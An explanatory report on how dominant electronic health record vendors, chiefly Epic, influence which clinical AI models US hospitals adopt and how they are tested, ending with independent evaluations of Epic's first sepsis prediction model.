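# How dominant electronic health record vendors shape oversight of clinical AI models

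## What is a health record vendor, and how does AI run in its software?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital uses to record, order and review patient care. Nurses use it to enter blood pressures, doctors to order drugs and scans, and laboratories to report results. EHR vendors make and supply this software, and the largest in the United States are Epic, Oracle Health and Meditech. Hospitals now also run much of their clinical AI inside the EHR, including scores that warn of a coming emergency and programs that draft doctors' notes. The vendor may therefore make an AI model, supply its input data and control the screen that shows its results. This role affects which models reach clinicians, who tests them, and whether anyone outside the vendor and the hospital can examine them.

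About 10% of US acute care hospitals (those that treat short-term illness and injury) had a certified EHR system in 2008, and 96% had one by 2021, according to *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026). The HITECH Act, a 2009 law, set aside $27 billion to reward adoption and penalized hospitals that did not adopt EHRs. EHRs now "mediate most of what happens in hospitals", according to *Electronic Health Record Transitions* (Bates and Ratwani, 2023).

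### Who supplies the software

Market shares usually come from the research firm KLAS. Its latest count, Tate and Warburton's *US Acute Care EHR Market Share 2026*, came out in May 2026 and covers the market through the end of 2025. The hospital shares below and Epic's share of beds are KLAS figures from Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. The other two vendors' bed shares are a year older and come from Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic sees biggest year for hospital EHR growth*.

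| Vendor | Share of US acute care hospitals, end of 2025 | Share of US acute care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | 43.7% | 56.9% (end of 2025) |
| Oracle Health | 21.9% | 22.1% (end of 2024) |
| Meditech | 14.7% | 12.7% (end of 2024) |

Epic has a larger share of beds than of hospitals because its customers are, on average, bigger. Neither column counts patients. Epic claims that more than 325 million patients have records in its software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (August 2026), but that is a company total, not a market share. The same article gives Epic 43.7% of the acute care market, which matches KLAS's year-end figure for Epic's share of hospitals.

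The KLAS figures are approximate. KLAS counts signed contracts, so it may assign a hospital to its new vendor before the new software is running. For two years, Oracle Health has also declined to list its new contracts, and KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* acknowledges that the count may miss some of them, mostly at smaller hospitals. Neither problem is likely to change the ranking.

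Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of firms' squared market shares. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that the index for hospital EHRs rose from 1,452 in 2012 to over 2,500 in 2018, then US regulators' threshold for a highly concentrated market. KLAS's 2025 hospital shares for the five largest vendors give a sum of about 2,670.

### Why hospitals rarely change vendor

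Replacing an EHR means reconnecting the laboratory, radiology and many other systems, moving years of patient data, and retraining nearly all staff. KLAS says the decision alone often takes years. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who regard Epic as a monopoly, estimate that leaving it would cost a large health system hundreds of millions of dollars to over $1 billion. Moving to Epic or extending it costs a similar amount. Becker's Hospital Review's *10 most expensive EHR projects of ’25* lists $1.2 billion at Northwell Health in New York and $800 million at Trinity Health in Michigan. Smaller institutions pay less. Children's Minnesota is spending $175 million over roughly 15 months to replace two older systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The cost of 4 health system Epic projects*.

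Large projects can also stall. The Department of Veterans Affairs began moving its hospitals to Oracle's software in 2020, but only 17 of its 170 medical centers had switched by September 2026. *Lawmakers to subpoena Oracle execs as EHR project costs rise* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the contract's cost ceiling had nearly tripled to $27 billion by then.

Care usually slows for a while after a hospital changes its EHR. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* (Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 40 publications on such changes. The four studies that timed clinical visits or work in the EHR all found that productivity fell immediately after the change. A glaucoma practice recovered in six months. At the health system Intermountain, emergency department waits took up to a year to recover, and new patient visits and laboratory orders were still down when the study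 ended. The effects on safety were mixed. At one hospital system, drug interaction alerts rose sixfold until staff adjusted the new software, but a study of 17 hospitals found no link between changing EHRs and deaths or readmissions. Many of these studies followed a single institution from a homegrown system to a commercial one, so they are a less reliable guide to what happens when a hospital switches from one large vendor to another.

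Epic's defenders point out that any complex business software is expensive to replace, and that hospitals choose Epic after long evaluations. Hospitals do switch vendors. In 2025, Oracle Health lost a net 56 hospitals and Epic gained 77, many of them from Oracle. Yet 35% of the Oracle customers KLAS sampled said either that they might leave or that they "want to leave but can't". A hospital that dislikes one AI model can turn it off but is very unlikely to replace its whole record system over it, so the threat of losing customers puts little pressure on a vendor to improve any single model.

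A hospital that moves to one large vendor can also lose some control over its own software. Staff quoted in *From “Local Control” to “Dependency”*, a study of such moves, said they used to make changes themselves, including changes for safety, and now had to wait for the vendor's employees to make them.

### From a measurement to an alert

Epic's deterioration index, as used at Stanford Hospital, is a well-documented example of a vendor model, meaning an AI model supplied by the EHR vendor. The index estimates the risk that an inpatient will soon need a rapid response team or intensive care, suffer cardiac arrest, or die. The study *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes how it works there.

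First, data enter the record. The index uses the most recent value of each of 31 clinical measures. The vendor designs the fields for the data, but the hospital controls this step in practice because its staff decide what to measure and when to chart it. If a nurse charts a pulse two hours late, the model uses an older pulse until then.

The software then computes a score from 0 to 100 for every inpatient every 15 minutes. It multiplies each measure by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to the score, a method known as logistic regression. Epic, the record vendor, also developed the formula and built it into its platform, according to the trial protocol *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*.

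The score then has to cross a threshold, which Stanford chose. The hospital tested the index on 6,232 of its own patients, looking for warnings 6 to 18 hours before an emergency, and set the threshold at 65.

The last step is the alert. When the score reaches 65, the software notifies the patient's nurse and physician and prompts them to meet and go through a checklist. The vendor's software delivers the message, but the hospital decides who receives it and what they should do. Other hospitals make other choices. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review, found five common designs: a pop-up that the clinician must dismiss, a score shown on a dashboard without an alert, a ranked list of high-risk patients, a link to a set of suggested orders, and a message to a particular team.

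Who controls the weights varies by model. Epic's first model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, used fixed weights. In November 2022, Epic released a second version that trains on each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic still supplies the design and the training procedure for that version.

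A hospital can also build its own model, which makes it the model maker and gives it control of both the formula and the threshold. It still needs the vendor's software to get data out and to show the result to a clinician. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one institution ran its own model on Epic's computing platform, which refreshed each patient's score every 30 minutes and colored it green, orange or red in a patient list. The developers chose the color cutoffs themselves (*A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients*). Another team ran its model outside Epic, on Microsoft's cloud, pulling patient data through Epic's data interface and returning the prediction as an EHR alert (*Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*). *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a general framework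 that Stanford researchers built for this kind of work. With a third-party model, one from a company other than the hospital or its EHR vendor, the outside firm holds the formula and depends on the same two connections.

### Predictive models and generative features

All of the models above are predictive, meaning that they estimate the chance of a particular event. Hospitals most often use such models to predict risks in inpatients and to find outpatients who need follow-up, according to a national survey analyzed in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025).

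Generative features produce text. Epic's assistant for clinicians, Art, summarizes a patient's chart before a visit, and a related tool listens to the conversation and drafts the note for the clinician to review. Fierce Healthcare reported in August 2026 that more than 300 healthcare organizations use the summaries. A month later, Oracle Health launched similar tools for hospital nurses, with voice search, summaries and bedside charting (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*).

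The two kinds of AI require different tests. A predicted event either happens or does not, so a hospital can count how often the model was right. A chart summary might leave out an allergy or misstate a dose, and someone has to compare it with the chart to find such errors. Epic is also developing Curiosity, a model that belongs to both groups. It is a generative model trained on patient records from Epic's customers, and it forecasts outcomes such as readmission and stroke by generating likely future courses of care. Twenty organizations are working to validate it, and Epic plans to release it within its EHR in March 2027.

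### How to measure a predictive model

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. A model flags 40 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 who don't develop it.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags: here 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged: 855 of 950, or 90%.
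- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 40 of 135, or about 30%.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. With an AUROC of 0.8, the sicker patient gets the higher score in 80 of 100 such pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.
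- Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk: of 100 patients to whom the model gives a 20% risk, about 20 should develop the condition.
- Alert burden is the volume of alerts that staff must handle: here 135 alerts to find 40 cases, or about 3.4 alerts per case.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

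The top line is the share of all patients who are correctly flagged, and the bottom line adds those who are falsely flagged. With the numbers above, this gives 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If only 1% of patients develop sepsis and the model is just as good, the result falls to about 7.5%, and staff answer roughly 13 alerts for each real case.

AUROC does not capture this, because it does not depend on the threshold or on how common the condition is. It is useful for comparing how well models rank patients. For instance, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled five studies of Epic's model for unplanned readmissions and found an AUROC of 0.70, compared with the 0.73 Epic had reported from one site. But a hospital deciding whether to switch on an alert also needs the sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold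 it will use. The review *Transforming sepsis management* makes this point about sepsis models.

AUROC also doesn't measure calibration. If a model halved every patient's predicted risk, its AUROC would stay the same because the ranking wouldn't change, but every prediction would become too low. One common check is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), where lower is better. Clinicians can easily mistake a score for a probability. At Stanford's cutoff of 65, the deterioration index's positive predictive value and sensitivity were both about 20%. Only about one in five flags was right, so a score of 65 did not mean a 65% risk.

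When a model scores patients all day, a tester can count each patient once, by the highest score of the stay, or count every score separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examines how this choice can change the results. The number of alerts staff receive also depends on how often the software computes a score and how long it waits before alerting again. A patient who stays above the threshold for a full day would set off 96 alerts at 15-minute intervals, but only two if the software paused for 12 hours after each one. In *P-WIN deployment*, a model for pediatric intensive care used a 12-hour pause, and its developers hid the alerts from clinicians while they measured its performance. Without a pause, staff may stop responding. In one case in the review *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic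 Health Record Systems*, nurses ignored most of the alerts, and the software kept repeating them for the same patients because nobody had answered.

Someone has to test clinical AI models and act on the results. A hospital can test a model on its own patients before switching it on and periodically afterwards. Outside auditors, such as researchers or regulators who neither made nor use the model, can examine it if they get access to it and to patient data. Governments can set rules for vendors and hospitals, including what a vendor must disclose to have its software certified.

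## How do vendors influence which AI models hospitals use?

Among US hospitals that used AI in 2025, 75% had at least one tool from their EHR vendor and 88% had at least one from a third party, as Richwine, Everson and Nong found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026). EHR vendors therefore have competition, but they can make their own models easier to adopt than anyone else's. A vendor can include its models in the contract, deliver them in software updates, control how and on what terms outside products connect to the record, and announce a competing feature before a hospital buys one elsewhere.

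### Who supplies the models

The best national figures come from a yearly American Hospital Association survey of hospital technology. Richwine and colleagues analyzed answers collected from 2,203 nonfederal acute care hospitals between April and October 2025, weighting them to represent all such hospitals. They found that 81% used AI, with 69% using predictive AI and 77% using generative AI. The most common use was ambient documentation, which drafts notes from recorded visits (73%), followed closely by predicting inpatients' risks.

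In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI within their EHR, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which used answers from 2,174 hospitals. By 2025, the share had nearly doubled to 61%. The 77% figure for 2025 is higher because it also counts tools that run outside the EHR.

Both surveys asked where the models came from. The table gives percentages of the hospitals that used each kind of AI.

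| Source | Predictive AI, 2024 | Predictive AI, 2025 | Generative AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHR vendor | 78% | 74% | 61% |
| Third party | 51% | 68% | 85% |
| Hospital's own staff | 48% | 55% | 29% |

*Sources: Everson and colleagues for 2024; Richwine and colleagues for 2025.*

The columns add up to more than 100% because many hospitals use several sources. A hospital with one vendor model and twenty third-party models counts the same as a hospital with the opposite mix, so these figures can't show what share of all models comes from vendors. "Own staff" doesn't always mean that a hospital built a model from scratch. Richwine and colleagues think it mostly means adapting a commercial product, for instance by rewriting the instructions given to a language model.

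Where hospitals get their AI depends heavily on the task. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft replies to patients' messages, 77% relied only on their EHR vendor, as did 67% of those that used it for discharge summaries. But 83% of those that used chatbots to talk to patients relied only on other sources, as did 73% of those that used AI to read medical images. The vendor's tools are strongest for work that staff already do on the vendor's screens. A sepsis model needs a steady supply of vital signs and laboratory results from the record, while a note-writing tool needs mainly a recording of the conversation and a place to put the note. That may be why third parties do better in generative AI.

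People often quote a figure of 80% for vendor-supplied models. For example, *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a paper from Idem Labs, which sells AI audits, gives it as the share of hospitals using AI that use models from their EHR vendor. The figure probably comes from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*, a September 2025 data brief from ONC, the federal office that certifies health record software. Everson and colleagues give a nearly identical figure from the 2024 survey, 78%, and clearly define it as a share of hospitals that use predictive models. That is about 60% of all hospitals. The 80% figure does not mean that vendors make 80% of the models in use. It covers predictive AI and should not be applied to generative AI, where third parties reach more hospitals.

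### Bundled models and software updates

A vendor bundles a model when it includes the model in a product the hospital already pays for. Idem Labs reports that Meditech includes generative AI in the subscription to Expanse, its EHR, and that Epic supplies chart summaries, message drafts and note-writing within its standard contracts. Idem Labs has a commercial interest in showing that hospitals adopt AI with too little scrutiny, so its account warrants some caution. Still, vendors clearly supply a great deal of AI with their records. Epic offers 120 ready-made AI features and said in March 2026 that more than 85% of its customers used its AI, according to Fierce Healthcare. Meditech introduced its own ambient listening tools inside Expanse the same month, HIT Consultant reported.

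A hospital usually has to choose a supplier, review its security, negotiate a contract and find the money to adopt a third-party model, while it may only have to decide whether to switch on a bundled one. But the low starting price may not last. Chris Belmont, then interim chief information officer of Tallahassee Memorial HealthCare in Florida, worried about how Epic would recover its AI investment and said the cost could be significant for his organization, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems navigate Epic’s growing AI portfolio*.

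Hospitals could lose even the decision to switch a model on if vendors deliver it through software updates. Idem Labs names athenahealth as a vendor that distributes AI features through routine updates at no extra charge. At Epic, it says, each customer activates features when it configures or upgrades its software. Of the two Epic customers that Becker's Hospital Review interviewed, Stanford Health Care reviews Epic's tools for fairness, usefulness and reliability, and Tallahassee Memorial chose a handful to start with.

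Idem Labs goes further and claims that 70% to 80% of AI deployments arrive as "default activations" of features in the EHR contract. The hospital surveys can't confirm this because they cover who developed a model, not how it came into use. Using the survey data, Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals that did not know who had developed their machine learning models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Models that arrive without a purchase could explain the increase, but so could surveys sent to the wrong person. The evidence that updates alone put clinical models in front of staff is weak.

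### Access to data and screens

Third-party models usually connect to the record through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another. The vendor decides which APIs to build.

By its own count, Epic publishes specifications for over 800 free APIs. Epic (2026) reported in April that its Showroom, a marketplace for apps that connect to its software, listed more than 1,000 apps, over 200 more than in September 2025. These totals aren't limited to AI, and they don't show whether an app can reach everything it needs.

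Developers complain mostly about that last point. At a conference in November 2026, a reporter from the health news site STAT asked Epic executives about complaints from outside developers and hospital customers who had struggled to get access or help (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, replied that the choice of apps belongs to patients and health systems, and that Epic cannot act as gatekeeper for all of them. His colleague Antonia Papajani added that developers can use Epic's public developer site without the company's approval, and that anonymous complaints are hard to answer without details.

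Brendan Keeler, a specialist in health data connections at the consultancy HTD Health, argued that a connection is only as useful as the functions the vendor makes available through it. If Epic has not built an API for a step, a developer may have to use software that operates Epic's screens as a person would. Howard accepted that such software is sometimes useful but said direct connections are faster and cheaper to run.

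Howard and Keeler could both be right, since a hospital may be free to approve any app it likes even if the app can't place a warning where nurses will see it. It is unclear how often this happens to clinical models because the complaints were anonymous, though some disputes over access have gone to court.

Epic also steers hospitals through recommendations. Its Toolbox program sets out preferred ways to integrate certain kinds of software and highlights third-party apps that follow them, including the note-writing tool Suki, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic building out agentic AI*. Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026* describes another program, Launchpad, which guides hospitals through adopting AI uses that Epic considers valuable. Hospitals can ignore this advice, but those with few technical staff are likely to find a recommended and already tested option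 attractive. That option will be either Epic's own tool or a product built the way Epic prefers.

### Fees and terms

The terms of access can matter as much as the technology. Epic runs a support program for outside developers. Keeler said that some of them remain concerned about the intellectual property language in its agreement, though he acknowledged that Epic had made changes to the program. Howard replied that the company's goal was to provide support. A developer that asks for technical help may need to explain how its product works to a company that sells, or might soon sell, a competing one. Developers therefore have reason to be careful, although this is not evidence that Epic has misused what it learned.

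Fees may become a larger issue as AI agents spread. These programs carry out tasks in several steps, often by using other software, and one agent might make many requests to the health record during a single job. Who would pay for the extra traffic came up in the November discussion. Free API specifications do not settle that question, because a developer still has to build, test and maintain a connection at each hospital.

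### Agent Factory and Connectors

Epic now also supplies hospitals with tools for building their own AI. Agent Factory, which it previewed in March 2026, is a platform for building, running and monitoring agents. Staff assemble an agent in a visual builder, without writing code, and can give it the hospital's policies and reference material, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026). Early adopters are already using it, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027.

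Advocate Health, a large hospital system, uses agents from the platform to prepare charts for inpatient pharmacy and infusion treatment, according to Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026). ECU Health uses it to summarize patients' stays for case managers at all nine of its hospitals. Epic reports that this saves about 20 hours of chart review a week. In August, however, Epic credited a similar saving at ECU to a different tool, which summarizes requests to transfer patients. Both are the vendor's accounts of early customers, and neither measures the summaries' accuracy.

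Epic's Agent Factory gives hospitals more freedom to design AI for their own needs. It also makes them more dependent on Epic, because the agents run on Epic's platform and, as an Epic executive told MedCity News, within its "existing guardrails and controls." A hospital might reasonably report such an agent as its own work in a survey, even though it could not keep the agent if it changed vendors. As these platforms spread, it will become harder to distinguish vendor models from hospital models.

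On October 21, 2026, Epic launched Connectors, which lets its agents find information and perform tasks in third-party apps (Landi, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, 2026). Developers can link their apps to Epic's three assistants (Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing) and to the agents that hospitals build in Agent Factory. From March 2027, developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Showroom.

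Connectors may help a third-party company reach clinicians without building its own place in the EHR, but requests still go through Epic's assistant, Art. When a clinician asks Art a question, the company depends on Art to query its app and pass on the answer properly.

Third parties would have more independence if their agents could work inside Epic. Papajani said Epic would build these incoming connections "at the same time" as the outgoing ones planned for 2027. Both would use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI applications to data and tools. She gave no release month for the incoming connections and did not list the functions they would open. Keeler expects them to have the same limits as the existing APIs. If he is right, the new standard will make connections easier to build but won't let outside agents do much more than outside apps can today.

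### Waiting for Epic, and dropping other suppliers

A vendor can influence a hospital's purchase before the vendor's own product exists. In *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (Healthcare Financial Management Association, 2026), Kevin Coloton, who runs HURC, a company that manages hospital billing, said that many organizations now call themselves "Epic-first." They judge other suppliers differently, he said, if Epic offers the same function or plans to offer it soon. Coloton thinks this is sensible because the hospitals have already spent so much on Epic.

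A vendor's timing can affect which note-writing software a hospital chooses. In 2025, when third-party products were already widespread, Epic announced that it would release its own AI note-writing tool in early 2026. That autumn, a hospital using Epic's records system could buy a third-party product immediately or wait a few months for Epic's. By August 2026, clinicians in more than 70 specialties were using Epic's tool.

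Hospitals have some reason to trust such announcements. At its August 2026 meeting, Epic reviewed 167 projects from the year before and reported finishing 84 on time. Most of the others were still in progress. A hospital that waits for a promised feature has a fair chance of getting it, but may go without a useful tool for longer than expected. It also can't compare the planned feature's accuracy with that of a product it could test today.

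The same preference leads some hospitals to drop suppliers they already have. Coloton said that specialized products still have value, but that hospitals prefer to cut suppliers when a larger, integrated company offers a near equivalent. Srulik Dvorsky, chief executive of the health technology company TailorMed, agreed that a hospital has no reason to add a supplier for something Epic does well, but he expects many tasks to remain outside Epic's plans.

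This testimony comes from people who sell to hospitals. They see many purchasing decisions, but HFMA names no hospital that waited or canceled a contract and doesn't say how many did. Bruce (2026), in *What Epic still can't replace*, also reports exceptions, with leaders at HealthPartners, Penn Medicine and Seattle Children's describing where third-party tools still win over Epic's. The 2025 survey found third-party AI in 88% of hospitals that used any AI, which suggests hospitals were not abandoning it. But that survey closed in October 2025, before Epic released its own note-writing tool, so it could not have picked up any cancellations that followed. The 2026 survey should be a much better test of whether hospitals are dropping third-party tools.

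### Does a leading vendor cause hospitals to adopt AI?

Hospitals that use a leading EHR vendor are more likely to have predictive models. Huang and colleagues studied 2,562 hospitals in 2023 and 2024 and identified the leading vendors by market share. Of the hospitals that used one of these vendors, 92.1% had machine learning or other predictive models in their EHR, compared with 56.7% of the rest. Some of that gap reflects other differences between the hospitals, since leading vendors tend to have larger customers. After the researchers adjusted for hospital size, ownership, location, health system membership and several other characteristics, the gap was 20.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 24.0).

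This association does not prove that the vendor caused the adoption. Hospitals that can afford an expensive EHR may also have more technical staff or more ambitious leaders, neither of which the study measured. Or a hospital that already wanted to use AI may have chosen a vendor for its large AI catalog. The study also counted any machine learning in the EHR, whoever made it, so even a causal effect would not show that vendors steer hospitals toward their own models.

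In later work, Richwine and colleagues also adjusted for hospitals' operating margins and still found that Epic customers were 21 percentage points more likely than others to use predictive AI and 20 points more likely to use generative AI. Profitability therefore doesn't explain much of the gap, though a hospital's margin is a poor guide to its technical staff's skills. A stronger test would be to follow hospitals that change vendors and compare them with similar hospitals that don't. The many recent moves from Oracle Health to Epic would make such a study possible.

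In 2025, Epic customers seem mostly to have used Epic's AI models in addition to third-party models, not in place of them. Richwine and colleagues found that, among hospitals that used predictive AI, Epic customers were 39 percentage points more likely than others to have a model from their EHR vendor. For generative AI, the difference was 42 points. Epic customers were 4 points less likely than other hospitals to use third-party models for predictive AI and equally likely to use them for generative AI, with neither difference statistically significant. This is a rough test of whether Epic's position shut out competitors, because a hospital that dropped nine of its ten outside suppliers would still count as a third-party customer.

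Chen and Yan (2026) measured concentration among hospitals in *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning*. They calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index from each hospital's share of inpatient admissions in its region, so a region where one hospital treats nearly everyone scores high whichever EHR that hospital uses. Economists apply the same index to EHR vendors, but Chen and Yan state that theirs does not measure vendor concentration.

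The researchers found little connection between competition among hospitals and the use of AI. Hospitals in highly concentrated regions were 6.7 percentage points more likely to use generative AI both inside and outside the EHR, but no more likely to use it at all. The confidence interval for the first result, 0.2 to 13.2, only just excludes zero, and the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for chance findings. Membership in a health system was much more strongly associated with AI use. Hospitals that belonged to one were 31 to 40 percentage points more likely to use each type of AI both inside and outside the EHR. A parent system often chooses the EHR for all of its hospitals, so any study of vendor influence has to separate the vendor's effect from the system's.

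### The case for vendor supply

EHR vendors have advantages over third parties in supplying models because they know how their software stores a blood pressure or a laboratory result, and they control the screen where a score will appear. A third party has to connect its model to both the stored data and the screen, and keep those connections working as the EHR changes.

A single supplier also gives the hospital one company to call when something breaks. If a third-party model stops producing scores, the fault might lie in the model, the electronic health record or the connection between them, and each company can blame the other. Having one supplier does not transfer legal responsibility to that supplier, though. Idem Labs argues that liability for errors in AI summaries falls on the health system, not the vendor.

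Access for small hospitals is probably the most important argument for vendor-supplied models. Belmont said that Tallahassee Memorial was too small to build AI on its own, and that Epic gave it the benefits without that burden. Survey data support him on the difficulty of building, since among hospitals using predictive AI in 2025, members of health systems were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to have developed some of it themselves. Independent hospitals are much more likely to need someone else's model, and those that can't build one may also struggle to test one.

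Yet vendor supply has not closed the gap in AI use between hospitals. Huang and colleagues found that in 2023 and 2024, 65.0% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds used machine learning in their EHR, compared with 94.4% of those with 400 or more. The figure was 83.8% in metropolitan areas, 61.3% outside them, and 57.4% among critical access hospitals, a federal category of small and mostly rural hospitals. In 2025, critical access hospitals were still 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, after adjustment for other characteristics. For generative AI, the difference was 3 points and not statistically significant.

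Hospitals' use of AI may depend partly on what their vendor offers. In 2024, 48.8% of Epic hospitals used generative AI within their EHR, compared with 15.6% of Oracle hospitals, 14.3% of Meditech hospitals and 3.0% of those using CPSI/Evident, a smaller vendor. Everson and colleagues found that 25.4% of rural hospitals used it, compared with 35.5% of urban ones. But after they accounted for the hospital's vendor, its experience with predictive AI and other characteristics, rural hospitals were no less likely to be using generative AI or planning to within a year.

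Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that the association between a leading vendor and the use of machine learning was larger in small hospitals than in medium-sized ones, perhaps because small hospitals have fewer other ways to get it. This fits the argument that vendors bring AI to hospitals that could not build it, although the same doubts about cause apply. The benefit therefore depends on which EHR a small hospital has. A hospital whose vendor has few AI products must find a third party or go without, and critical access hospitals that used generative AI in 2025 were 7 percentage points less likely than other hospitals that used it to get it from a third party.

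## What did independent tests of Epic's first sepsis model find?

Sepsis develops when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. More than 1.7 million Americans get it each year, and at least 350,000 adults with sepsis die in the hospital or leave for hospice care, according to *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022). Early antibiotics can save lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast pulse have many other causes, and no single test confirms the diagnosis. A model that rechecks every patient's record several times an hour might notice a worrying pattern before a busy nurse or doctor does.

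Hundreds of US hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model before any independent researcher published a test of it. Most later tests found that it ranked patients by sepsis risk less accurately than Epic had reported, and that its alerts often came after clinicians had begun to act. In one randomized trial, however, patients got antibiotics sooner when clinicians could see the alerts.

### How version 1 worked

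Epic built version 1 from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Like the deterioration index, it is a logistic regression, based on a weighted sum of its inputs, and every hospital got the same weights. Epic used a "penalized" form, which keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones, so the model is less likely to fit quirks of its training patients.

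The model's inputs include patients' demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The software turns them into a score from 0 to 100. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

University of Colorado Health licensed the model in 2017 and was calculating scores at five hospitals by June of that year, according to *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019). By mid-2021, 170 Epic customers used the model, Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

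### The Michigan test

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. Their health system, Michigan Medicine, had a license to use it. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, chaired the health system's machine learning oversight committee and had grown curious about vendors that disclosed little about their tools.

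The team used scores the software had computed every 15 minutes for 27,697 adults, over 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a hospitalization as sepsis if it met surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a sepsis diagnosis code plus two signs of widespread inflammation and one of organ damage within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalizations (7%) involved sepsis.

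In the Michigan team's test, the model's AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model was also poorly calibrated.

Some news coverage misread the main result. Tech Brew's *Study disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse reported* (2021) said the model was correct only 63% of the time. That figure was the model's AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, not how often it is correct. At the threshold Michigan used, the model classified about 80% of hospitalizations correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have been right for 93% of them, because most patients don't get sepsis.

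At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33%, its specificity 83% and its positive predictive value 12%. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis. That number would have risen to 15 if the software had alerted only once per patient, when the score first crossed the threshold, Healthcare Innovation reported. It would have been 109 if staff had re-evaluated patients at every crossing to find sepsis in the next four hours.

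The researchers also asked how often the model found patients whom clinicians had missed. They considered treatment timely if antibiotics were started before sepsis began or within three hours afterward. The model flagged 183 patients who did not get timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

The model caught about 21% of the sepsis patients who were treated late, which is low for a tool meant to find cases that people overlook. It missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, and 60% of them got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. Adding the 183 late-treated patients whom the model caught gives a total of roughly 870. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* incorrectly describes the 7% figure as the share of late-treated patients whom the model caught.

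### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic said a threshold of 6 was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while attending physicians and nurses needed a higher one. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

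Epic's argument about the threshold is weak. Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6 for its own alerts, which was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but found fewer than a third of the sepsis cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic had a better point about the 183 patients, since earlier treatment might have helped some of them. But to find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, about 38 for every additional patient.

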